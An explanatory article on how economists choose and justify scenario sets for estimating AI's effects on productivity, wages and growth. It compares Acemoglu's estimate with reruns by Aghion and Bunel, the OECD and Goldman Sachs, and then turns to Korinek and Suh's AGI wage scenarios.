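# Choosing and Justifying Scenario Sets for AI Economic Impact Analysis

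## What a scenario set is and what goes into one

A scenario set is a small group of described futures that an analyst runs through the same model and presents side by side. Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) use these sets because their estimates of its effects on output, wages and jobs differ enormously, and a single number would hide the disagreement. The futures usually have plain names such as slow, moderate and fast. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a paper from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), considers slow, medium and fast adoption of AI over ten years. It estimates that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries whose work is most exposed to AI.

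The analyst first projects a no-AI path, which is how the economy would develop if AI did not exist. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's institute, uses growth of 2 percent a year for this path. The analyst then chooses the inputs that describe AI, writes one column of values for each scenario, runs the model on each column, and reports how much each result differs from the no-AI path. A scenario name such as "fast" stands for a column of values, and two analysts may use the same name for very different values.

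The no-AI path is easy to forget when reading the results. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year without AI is about 22 percent larger after ten years. If an analyst finds that AI raises gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output) by 3 percent over that decade, she means the economy ends up about 26 percent larger instead of 22 percent.

### Scenarios, forecasts and sensitivity tests

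The United Nations' climate science panel, which has worked with scenarios for decades, defines a scenario as a "coherent, internally consistent, and plausible" description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached (IPCC 2007). A forecast gives the outcome the forecaster thinks most likely. If she forecasts 2 percent growth for next year and growth turns out to be 4 percent, she was wrong. Events cannot refute a scenario in this way, though an analyst can still choose one badly.

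A conditional forecast falls between a scenario and a forecast because it predicts an outcome assuming that a given scenario happens. For example, it might predict how much higher productivity will be if half of all suitable work uses AI by 2035. A conditional forecast is wrong only if the scenario happens and the predicted outcome does not. Climate scientists use a similar concept, the projection. *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, from California's utilities regulator (CPUC), defines a projection as the climate system's simulated response to a scenario of future emissions.

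A model run is a conditional forecast only if the analyst vouches for the model as well as the arithmetic, and she may not. Korinek and colleagues warn that their model leaves out the loop in which layoffs depress spending and weaker spending causes more layoffs. So they are not claiming that unemployment would reach the model's figure even if their inputs came true exactly.

In a sensitivity test, the analyst changes one input, holds the others fixed, and sees how much the result changes. Korinek and colleagues assume in all three of their scenarios that wages in office and professional jobs close half the gap to their new level within a year. They then rerun the model with wages that close only a quarter or a tenth of the gap in that time. The reruns measure how much the unemployment results depend on the speed of wage adjustment, which Korinek and colleagues admit economists have not agreed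 on, and should not be read as additional scenarios.

Published work often puts forecasts and scenarios on one chart. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) describes how the consultancy Oxford Economics sets three scenarios, called Breakthrough, Disruption and Disappointment, beside a baseline. The baseline is a forecast in which AI makes the US economy about 3.5 percent more productive over the next decade. The firm does not present the three scenarios as what it expects to happen.

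### The inputs, with contract review as the example

Suppose lawyers across the economy spend part of their time reviewing commercial contracts. Contract review is a task, and each review is one instance of it.

The affected task share is the fraction of all labour tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can do or help with at all. Contract review counts, for example, but repairing a roof does not. Most of the literature calls this share exposure. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) defines exposure as the working time that current AI could save, and cites research that found large gaps between this theoretical figure and actual use in several occupations.

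Diffusion is the share of the work AI could help with that is actually done using AI. If AI could help to review a hundred contracts, some may not go through an AI tool because the client forbids it or a partner doesn't trust it. Counting the firms that have bought AI overstates diffusion. Korinek and colleagues note that 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, but they start diffusion at 10 percent because those firms use it on few tasks and on only some instances of each. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages. An analyst who goes straight from "AI could do this" to "these jobs will go" skips adoption and the reassignment of tasks.

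The gain per task is the cost saving on each review that uses AI. Economists usually state it in logarithms, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small. A gain of 0.2 turns a $100 review into one that costs about $82. The two measures diverge at larger values, and a gain of 0.8 means the same money buys more than twice as many reviews.

The automation share is the fraction of those AI reviews that AI does outright, with no lawyer involved. In the rest, a lawyer works faster with AI's help. This input strongly affects who gets paid. When AI does the review alone, the lawyer's entire fee moves to the owners of the software and computers, even if the client saves only a few dollars. Oxford Economics' Breakthrough and Disruption scenarios, for example, have similar productivity gains, but in Disruption displaced workers struggle to find new roles. Unemployment rises, household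 spending weakens, and world growth in the 2030s averages 2.8 percent a year instead of about 3.

Analysts must also choose an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital (machines, buildings, software) replaces labour in the economy as a whole. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 5 percent more equipment per worker when the elasticity is 0.5, and about 20 percent more when it is 2. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. This elasticity is separate from the automation share. Software may replace a lawyer perfectly on one contract while the economy remains very hard to run without people, because many other tasks still need them. The supply of capital also matters. If new data centres arrive slowly, the owners of existing ones keep more of the gain, and in Korinek and colleagues'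 model the average wage can then fall below its no-AI path.

The last element is the timing of adoption, which most analysts assume follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the possible uses run out. In Santaniello and Moroz's baseline, adoption speeds up towards the end of this decade and reaches 80 percent of possible uses by 2040 in most advanced economies. Timing determines how much a one-off gain adds to annual growth. A 3 percent gain adds about 0.6 points a year if it arrives over five years, and 0.15 points if it takes twenty. Growth then drops back towards its old pace, which readers of headlines about "AI growth" often miss.

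### The basic formula

Three of these inputs, together with the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers), give a quick estimate of the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

TFP gain ≈ labour share × affected task share × diffusion × gain per task

The reasoning comes from Hulten's theorem, which *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies to AI. Under the theorem, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of total spending. The labour share appears because the affected task share covers only labour tasks, and labour is only part of production costs.

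To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let the labour share be 60 percent, the affected task share 40 percent, diffusion 50 percent and the gain per task 0.2. AI is then used in 20 percent of labour tasks (40 percent times 50 percent). It cuts the cost of each by about a fifth, which saves 4 percent of the economy's labour costs. Labour is 60 percent of all costs, so TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.024, or about 2.4 percent. Over ten years, that is roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year.

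This calculation does not use the automation share, so it gives the same TFP gain whether AI reviews every contract alone or lawyers review them with AI's help, although wages and labour shares may be very different in the two cases. The formula also does not give the rise in GDP, which is normally larger than the rise in TFP because firms add capital to take advantage of the cheaper methods. It is an approximation, and it is less accurate for large changes. For Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, it gives 3.2 percent, while the exact solution of their model gives 2.9 percent.

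### Why the tasks left to people hold back growth

The approximation is inaccurate for large gains partly because tasks depend on one another. The elasticity of substitution across tasks measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, extra output of an abundant task does little to make up for a scarce one.

Suppose closing a deal at a law firm takes two equally important tasks, reviewing the contract and negotiating with the other side, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. (These numbers are invented too.) If AI doubles the number of reviews while the amount of negotiating stays the same, the firm's output rises by a third. Ten times as many reviews raise it by about 82 percent. Even unlimited reviews would at most double output, because every deal still needs someone to negotiate it. If the elasticity were 2, a hundredfold increase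 in reviews would multiply output about thirty times.

Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and estimates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of his illustrative calculations, in which GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

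Weak links delay very fast growth but do not rule it out. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth does not explode until around 2060, once the last weak links are gone.

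How much to trust this depends on the elasticity, and the evidence on its value is thinner than the confident use of 0.5 might suggest. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Charles Jones wrote or co-wrote all three works that supply these arguments, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

### Four choices behind every set

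Whoever builds a scenario set has to settle which inputs vary, how far they vary, which ones move together, and whether to attach probabilities.

Readers are less likely to notice which inputs vary than any other choice in a scenario set. Korinek and colleagues vary the affected task share, diffusion, the gain per task, the automation share and several features of the job market between scenarios, but they keep the elasticity across tasks at 0.5 in all of them. The range of their results therefore doesn't reflect uncertainty about that elasticity. The same is true of any input an analyst holds fixed.

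An input's bounds are the lowest and highest values it takes across the scenario set. Because the basic formula multiplies its terms, the effect of the bounds depends heavily on which inputs change together. The table continues the invented example, with the same moderate case in every row.

| Inputs that vary (slow, moderate, fast) | Slow: TFP gain | Moderate: TFP gain | Fast: TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
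| Diffusion only (20%, 50%, 80%) | 1.0% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Diffusion, and gain per task (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Both of these, and affected task share (20%, 40%, 60%) | 0.2% | 2.4% | 11.5% |

The fast result is four times the slow one when only diffusion varies and forty-eight times when all three inputs do, though no single input looks outlandish. There is a decent argument for moving the inputs together, since firms will presumably adopt better AI more quickly. But the set then omits mixed cases, such as wide adoption of a tool that saves very little, and a reader cannot tell which input produced the spread.

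Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities and say that their scenarios are not predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute does attach probabilities, and climate scientists have argued for years over whether to do so. Leaving them out avoids false precision, but it also leaves readers to supply their own, and readers given three scenarios may well assume that the middle one is the most likely.

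### Grounds for a bound

An analyst who sets diffusion at 20 percent in one scenario and 80 percent in another should be able to say why she did not pick 10 and 95. The possible grounds are these:

- History: she can use what earlier technologies did, although MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* warns that looking to the past may tie people too closely to old trends.
- Theory: some limits follow from definitions or from the structure of the model, as when Korinek and colleagues cap the affected task share at 62.4 percent, the share of US workers in cognitive occupations, because their model gives AI no physical work.
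- Expert ratings: people who know the work can judge task by task what AI could do, although in one widely used set of ratings the language model GPT-4 did some of the judging.
- The range of published estimates: she can span what other researchers have found, which Santaniello and Moroz put at a long-run productivity gain of anywhere from about 1 percent to more than 12, but researchers who borrow one another's data may all miss in the same direction.
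- The needs of a decision: a benefits office that can handle twice its usual number of claims has good reason to examine a future in which claims triple, whether or not anyone expects it.

Some bounds rest only on the analyst's judgement. Korinek and colleagues list a source or basis for every number they use, and they list their own assumption as the basis for the speed at which employers create openings for displaced workers, which they vary fivefold across their scenarios.

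## Acemoglu's productivity estimate and the studies that reran it

Analysts who take their scenario bounds from published estimates should know how those estimates were made, because several of the best known come from the same formula with different inputs. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied four inputs together and concluded that AI would raise US productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used their own values in the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. Economists at Goldman Sachs and the OECD also estimated much larger gains than Acemoglu did. These estimates date from the first years of ChatGPT, but analysts still base scenarios on them.

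### The four inputs

Acemoglu calculates each term in Hulten's theorem, the share of output that AI affects and the average cost saving, from two other numbers.

Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect 20 percent of US labour tasks, weighted by pay, and that firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23 percent of those within ten years. He therefore expects AI to be used in 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of tasks. (The 23 percent corresponds to diffusion in the basic formula.) He expects labour costs on each of these tasks to fall by 27 percent. Labour accounts for only 53.5 percent of costs in the industries that do this kind of work, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent. The TFP gain is then 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07 of a percentage point a year. Aghion and Bunel quote 0.7 percent, which comes from an earlier draft that used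 a labour share of 0.57.

He then lowers the estimated TFP gain to 0.53 percent by separating tasks that are easy for AI to learn from those that are hard. Easy tasks, such as keeping service records, have a clear measure of success, while hard ones, such as diagnosing a patient, depend on context and have no such measure. He classifies about 73 percent of the affected tasks as easy. For the rest he assumes a labour saving of 7 percent, which is half of what one experiment found in customer service and, as he more or less admits, a guess.

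Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise GDP by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years if firms invest modestly in response, and by 1.4 to 1.56 percent if there is an investment boom.

### Where the inputs came from

The 20 percent comes from a 2023 project in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate more than 19,000 task descriptions from a US government database. Acemoglu counts a task as affected only if AI could take on more than half of the activities in it. The ratings are slightly forward-looking, since they allow for software that developers might build on the language models available at the time.

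The evidence for the 23 percent is less suited to how Acemoglu uses it. Maja Svanberg and colleagues calculated the figure for computer vision, software that interprets images, by comparing what a system costs with what it saves. Acemoglu applies it to writing, analysis, clerical work and everything else on the list. He acknowledges that this is not a harmless step and that he had no other source.

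The 27 percent is the average result of two experiments. In one, customer service agents with an AI assistant worked about 14 percent faster. In the other, professionals finished short writing assignments 40 percent faster with ChatGPT. Acemoglu leaves out a third experiment, in which programmers finished a coding job about 56 percent faster, because the job was narrow and the coding assistant had been trained extensively on that kind of work. The customer service experiment took place in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, according to the *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief. Most of its participants worked in call centres in the Philippines.

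So none of the four inputs reflects an AI system newer than GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

Acemoglu tests his result by changing one assumption at a time. Adding the programmers raises the labour saving to 36 percent and the TFP gain to 0.89 percent. Letting the cost of computer vision fall by 10 percent a year, which he considers quite aggressive, raises the 23 percent to 30 percent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. Neither change is far-fetched, and making both gives a TFP gain of about 1.2 percent, nearly twice his headline number.

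### The same arithmetic with other numbers

Aghion and Bunel look for the range that the literature supports for each of the four inputs. For the affected task share, they find estimates from 18.5 to 68 percent and choose 60, the US figure from a cross-country study that rates the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks people do. They point out that Svanberg's 23 percent for the profitable share holds at current costs, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that pace the profitable share would reach about 50 percent in ten years. For the gain per task, they average all three experiments and get 40 percent, using the 25 percent gain that customer service workers reached after a few months instead of the 14 percent gain of the first month.

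Their result is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8 percent over ten years, which is 0.68 percentage points a year. The lowest values in their ranges give 0.07 points a year and the highest give 1.24. They call 0.68 a median, but it is the product of one preferred value for each input.

They also estimate AI's effect without task data, by comparing it with earlier technologies. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year as factories reorganized around electricity, and in the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer boom around 2000. If AI matched the electricity gain, annual growth would rise by 1.3 points, and if it matched the computer gain, by 0.8 points. The agreement with 0.68 is only partly reassuring, because both precedents are technologies already known to have succeeded.

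Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs had published a higher estimate in March 2023, of 1.5 extra points of US productivity growth a year for a decade. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists their job-based baseline, in which AI replaces 7 percent of US employment, complements 63 percent and leaves 30 percent unaffected. A rough reconstruction, which is not the bank's own calculation, shows how those shares could produce such a number. Growth of 1.5 points a year adds up to about 16 percent over ten years. If the replaced workers all find equally productive jobs, they supply about 7 of the 16 points. The complemented workers would have to become about 14 percent more productive to supply the rest, which is the gain in the customer service experiment. The complemented jobs don't need to change dramatically, and the estimate is high because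 AI affects 70 percent of all jobs.

In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) apply the formula to each industry and combine the results in a model that tracks which industries buy from which. They assume a 30 percent gain per task in every scenario. In slides on the same work, Filippucci and colleagues give diffusion rates of 23 percent in the low scenario and 40 percent in the high one, based on how quickly American firms took up electricity, computers and the internet. The low rate matches Acemoglu's 23 percent by coincidence, since his number comes from a cost comparison and theirs is a share of firms. They estimate TFP gains of 0.25 points a year in the low scenario and 0.6 in the high one. The gains in labour productivity are larger, at 0.4 to 0.9 points a year, because firms also add capital. A common rule of thumb for estimating them is to multiply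 the TFP gain by 1.5.

The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* replaces the two diffusion rates with three paths based on the adoption of earlier technologies: electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium), and mobile phones (fast). By 2034, between 30 and about 60 percent of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany would use AI in their core business, compared with 15 to 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan.

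The table compares the inputs. Goldman Sachs and the G7 paper report labour productivity, so their results here are divided by 1.5 to make them comparable. The OECD's affected task shares are calculated backwards from its results and include savings that one industry passes on to its customers.

| Estimate | Affected task share | Diffusion | Gain per task | Labour share | TFP gain (points a year) |
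|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.07 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, low | about a third | 23% | 30% | not applied | 0.25 |
| G7 paper, slow (US) | about a third | about 30% | 30% | not applied | about 0.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, high | about half | 40% | 30% | not applied | 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| G7 paper, fast (US) | about half | about 60% | 30% | not applied | about 0.9 |
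| Briggs and Kodnani | 70% of jobs | not separate | not separate | not separate | about 1.0 |

### Which input makes the difference

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's, and the affected task share contributes most to the gap. Their share is three times his, their diffusion 2.2 times and their gain per task 1.5 times, while the labour share hardly differs. Raising only the affected task share from 20 to 60 percent would increase Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.66 to about 2 percent. Using his 20 percent with Aghion and Bunel's other values would reduce their estimate from 0.68 to 0.23 points a year.

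This is a problem because the two sides also measure different things for this input. One uses a rating of the abilities a job calls for, and the other uses a count of tasks that AI could mostly do. Aghion and Bunel also assume that the exposed share of tasks is about the same as the exposed share of GDP, which they think is likely but do not show.

The OECD economists use the same GPT-4 ratings as Acemoglu but get a much larger share of exposed tasks. He drops every task that AI could only half do. He also ignores the most generous version of the ratings, which counts tasks that future software built on language models might speed up, because he thinks those gains are unlikely soon. The OECD's high scenario uses that version. The share is therefore a fifth in Acemoglu's paper and something like a half in the OECD's high scenario, and readers of either paper would have to check the details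 to learn why.

Summaries of this debate tend to miss a second difference, which is that Acemoglu applies the saving to labour costs only, while the OECD team applies it to all costs. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and office space she was using. This choice nearly doubles the result. Together with the larger affected task share, about a third against his 20 percent, it explains most of why their low scenario comes out nearly four times as high as his estimate, even though it uses the same 23 percent and almost the same gain per task. The OECD treatment seems reasonable where AI helps someone at a desk, but it is harder to accept for equipment that costs the same however quickly people work.

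Whoever uses the OECD's set should also notice what falls outside it. Acemoglu's estimate, at about 0.1 points of labour productivity a year, is below the 0.4 of the slow US scenario, and Goldman Sachs's 1.5 is above the 1.3 of the fast one. The OECD team took its bounds from the history of adoption, and made no attempt to cover what other economists had found. (Korinek and colleagues, in their 2026 model, did choose values to span the published estimates.)

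The formula also leaves out the effect of gains being concentrated in a few industries. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, model a case in which finance, computing and similar industries make enormous gains, customers want little more of what they sell, and workers and capital cannot move elsewhere. In this case, the concentration cuts the total gain by a third. Something similar happened to American makers of computers and electronics between 1995 and 2007, when their productivity rose by about 800 percent and their share of the economy shrank from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. But Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, find that the effect stays small if customers are willing enough to shift their spending, or if workers and capital can move freely.

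### The case for low bounds

Acemoglu regards 0.66 percent as a likely upper bound for several reasons. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small and medium-sized firms, which do much of the affected work, tend to be slow to adopt new technology. Reorganising a business around a new technology is costly, and productivity may stay flat for years before rising. He cites research that found this took twenty years or more for digital technologies. He also thinks the experiments tested AI on the kind of work that suits it best.

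He also doubts that everything AI adds to GDP is worth having. Students in one experiment valued Instagram and TikTok at about $53 a month on average, but would have paid about $19 a month to get everyone they knew off the platforms. From those figures he calculates that manipulative AI products could raise GDP by 2 percent and leave people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption. He calls the calculation very speculative, but his general point that GDP can rise while people become worse off doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it applies to any scenario set that reports only GDP.

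The objection about reorganisation is the strongest of these, and Aghion and Bunel use the same history to argue against him. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories had to abandon the central drive shaft and give each machine its own motor. Aghion and Bunel count AI's delay from the 1990s, when machine learning took over from hand-written rules, so they expect the gains within a few years. The OECD economists count from the launch of ChatGPT. Anyone who does the same and assumes a twenty-year delay will expect very little gain before the 2040s. History can reasonably justify a bound, but here the choice of starting date determines the answer, and the historical record doesn't show which date is right.

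Other critics object to what Acemoglu leaves out. He lists several ways in which AI can raise productivity and estimates two of them, taking over tasks and helping workers with the rest of their job. He does not estimate gains from better AI in tasks that software already does. He leaves out faster scientific discovery because he thinks it is unlikely to matter within ten years, and new tasks partly because he thinks the industry is not pursuing the useful ones. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a paper about AI's effects on the whole economy drops the most important ones at the start. This is a fair criticism of how people quote the paper, but less so of the paper itself, which lists the omissions openly. The 0.66 percent can be an upper bound only for the two effects he estimated.

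Aghion and Bunel also leave out discovery because they have no good way to measure it. For that reason, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel describe their own 0.68 as a lower bound in *Ignore the doomsayers*. But Aghion and Bunel's earlier paper also warns that a few large firms control the data and computing power AI needs, which could hold growth back. The estimate leaves out this effect too, so it is not a lower bound.

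### The assumption that AI stops improving

Cunningham finds in his October 2025 review that many economists' forecasts assume no further progress in AI. The inputs above support this finding to varying degrees.

Acemoglu's affected task share allows for new software built around 2023 models, but he holds the cost of AI constant in his 23 percent figure and its quality constant in his 27 percent figure. Aghion and Bunel let the cost fall but leave the quality unchanged. The OECD uses "expanded capabilities" to mean more software built on top of 2023 language models, not better AI. Its gain per task stays at 30 percent in the slow, medium and fast scenarios, and medium and fast differ only in how quickly firms adopt AI. The name "fast" is therefore easy to misread as fast progress in AI.

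It is reasonable for economists to work this way, because they can measure what existing systems do but can't run experiments on systems that don't exist yet. The results are sound enough as forecasts of what happens if AI stays roughly as it was. They become misleading when someone drops that condition and quotes 0.07 or 0.68 as what AI will do by 2034. The highest published estimate of this type is also a poor upper bound for a scenario set, because it describes the wide use of old AI. A collection of such estimates will look like a full range of outcomes but leave out every future in which the technology keeps improving.

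### What the 2026 evidence shows

The best test of the old inputs is a survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed American workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which they did and for which they regularly used generative AI. They ran the survey four times between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 respondents in each round.

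For two out of five tasks in the survey, more than 20 percent of the people who do the task use AI for it, and no task exceeds 70 percent. If those tasks are of ordinary size, workers already use AI in at least 8 percent of cases (two fifths times 20 percent), which is more than the 4.6 percent of tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to affect within ten years. The comparison is loose because his number is weighted by pay and counts only tasks in which AI saves money, while a worker in the survey may use AI for a small part of a task and save nothing. But his argument that slow adoption made even 4.6 percent too high now looks wrong.

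The survey casts nearly as much doubt on his critics' method. Ratings of which tasks AI could affect explain only 7 to 44 percent of the variation in which tasks people use it for, depending on the rating. Clerical work is rated high, but people use AI for it less than the ratings predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and modest technical skills may be the reason. Some work with low ratings has high use, typically where people have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs. Multiplying the share of affected tasks by a single diffusion rate wrongly assumes that adoption spreads evenly across those tasks. Workers with more AI experience also use it for more of their tasks, so adoption may well deepen even if the technology doesn't improve.

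Estimates of the gain per task have been updated less. Filippucci and colleagues reviewed seven experiments for their 2026 paper, the most recent of which ended in December 2023. The average gain is 37 percent, or 31 percent without the coding studies, which is close to what earlier studies had used. They also found that earlier authors, including Acemoglu, had confused time saved with the increase in output per hour. Someone who finishes a task in 40 percent less time can do 67 percent more of them in an hour, so treating the 40 percent as the productivity gain understates it. When all the results are expressed as output per hour, the average gain is around 50 percent. Filippucci and colleagues still used 30 percent, which they called conservative.

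Their new estimate for the United States is a TFP gain of up to 0.9 points a year, compared with 0.6 two years earlier. Raising diffusion from 40 to 60 percent, as in the fast G7 scenario, would be enough to produce the whole increase.

National statistics have not settled the matter. Imas's review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, finds real gains in many studies of particular workplaces but no clear effect yet in economy-wide data, much as with computers in the 1980s. This tells us little about the lower estimates, because a gain of 0.07 or even 0.25 points a year could not be distinguished from normal variation in productivity growth. A gain of 1.5 points would be easier to see, but its absence is only weak evidence against the Goldman Sachs figure, because on any S-shaped adoption path most of the gain comes in the later years.

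## Korinek and Suh's scenarios for the arrival of human-level AI

Economists who rerun Acemoglu's formula ask how widely firms will use roughly the AI of 2023. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what happens if machines keep taking over harder tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can do. Whether it ever arrives in their model depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If it does, machines eventually reach that limit; otherwise, some work always remains for people. Korinek and Suh vary only this assumption across their four scenarios.

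### How the model works

Korinek and Suh divide work into much smaller pieces than a job description does. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides, producing speech and reading students' expressions. They rank these pieces by how much computing a machine needs to do them, though people would rank them differently. Adding up a column of numbers takes almost no computing, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. Because the pieces are so small, they can also ignore new kinds of work. Prompt engineering is a new job, but they argue that it consists of old tasks such as reading a text, judging it and deciding whether to try again.

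An automation frontier marks the most complex task that machines can do. It rises exponentially at a constant rate, in line with long-run trends in computing power, and nobody in the model can change that rate. Machines and people are perfect substitutes in tasks below the frontier, and only people can do the tasks above it. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5.

How easily capital replaces labour across the economy therefore changes as the frontier moves. As long as people are scarce relative to the work only they can do, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is also 0.5. Once people are no longer scarce, some of them do the same tasks as machines, so an extra worker is worth as much as an extra machine and the elasticity is infinite.

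With an elasticity of 0.5, output per worker while labour is scarce is

Output = A ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)

Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital per worker and A is the level of productivity. In the simulations Φ starts at 0.608, K at 4.6 and A at 0.5, and A never changes. The second term in the brackets limits how much additional capital can raise output. At these starting values, even unlimited capital would raise output by only 52 percent.

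The table shows what the equations give if automation advances while capital stays at its starting level.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output (start = 100) | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59 | 82 |
| 58% | 94 | 101 |
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the work left to people, and lowers them by crowding more people into that work. Wages peak when machines can do about 58 percent of tasks. The simulations start slightly above that share, so automation by itself reduces wages from the first year, and wages can rise only if people save and invest in more machines.

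Wages are lowest when 82 percent of tasks are automated. There are then enough workers for each remaining task to get as much labour as an automated task gets capital, so one more worker adds no more to output than one more machine.

### The race between automation and capital

More capital keeps labour scarce for longer. Labour stays scarce as long as capital per worker is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do. This threshold is 9 when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. If machines will be able to do every task by some date, the capital needed to keep labour scarce grows without limit as that date approaches, and no rate of saving can keep up. Wages must therefore collapse before full automation in any scenario with an upper limit on task complexity.

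If task complexity has no upper limit, wages depend on the speed of automation. Korinek and Suh's parameters let the capital stock grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If the tasks left to people shrink by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year forever. Faster automation benefits workers until it removes 9 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, when wages grow by 18 percent. Beyond that, investment can't keep pace. At 15 percent, wage growth is down to 6 percent, and above 18 percent wages fall to the return on capital, even though there will always be tasks that only people can do. Korinek's summary of the work, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), also concludes that wages may decline even if full automation never happens.

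Whether task complexity has an upper limit is therefore less decisive for the scenarios. A limit that machines won't reach for a century has little effect on this decade, and even without a limit, workers aren't protected if too few tasks are hard enough to stay beyond machines. The number of tasks just beyond what machines can do matters more, but nobody has a good measure of it.

### The four scenarios

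Korinek and Suh took the dates for their two AGI scenarios from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. In May 2023 he estimated that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Upper limit on complexity? | Automation | Simulated output and wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No | 1% of the remaining human tasks a year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages nearly keep up |
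| Baseline AGI | Yes | Complete after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20, and growth settles at 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Yes | Complete after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years and growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | No | A rapid burst, then a slow decline in the remaining human tasks | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the aggressive scenario, machines can do about 84 percent of tasks after three years. That is just above the 82 percent at which wages would reach their lowest point without new investment, so investment has had almost no time to support wages. In the bout-of-automation scenario, investment catches up after the burst ends, and labor becomes scarce again. Korinek and Suh's example of such a burst is the rapid automation of office work while legal or cultural barriers protect other work.

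Wages collapse to 36 percent of their starting level. Nobody in the model becomes poor as a result, because a single representative household earns the wages and owns all the capital. The scenarios therefore show how income would shift from labor to capital, but not how many people would suffer, which depends on who owns the capital.

The growth rate of 18 percent deserves less weight than the direction of wages because it depends on parameter values that are not evidence about AI. It equals the productivity level (0.5) minus depreciation (0.10) and households' impatience (0.04), divided by a measure of how much households dislike uneven consumption (2). If productivity were 0.3, the growth rate would be 8 percent.

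Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions reverse the results of the main scenarios. The first adds a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, which earns 10 percent of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. The second lets machines take over research as well, so productivity keeps rising. Wages then grow quickly even after labour is no longer scarce. The four scenarios include neither force. Korinek and Suh think both are likely to operate but do not combine them in one model.

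They also calculate what a government would do if it cared only about wage growth. From year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario, it would hold automation below what is technically possible. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

### What the elasticity across tasks changes

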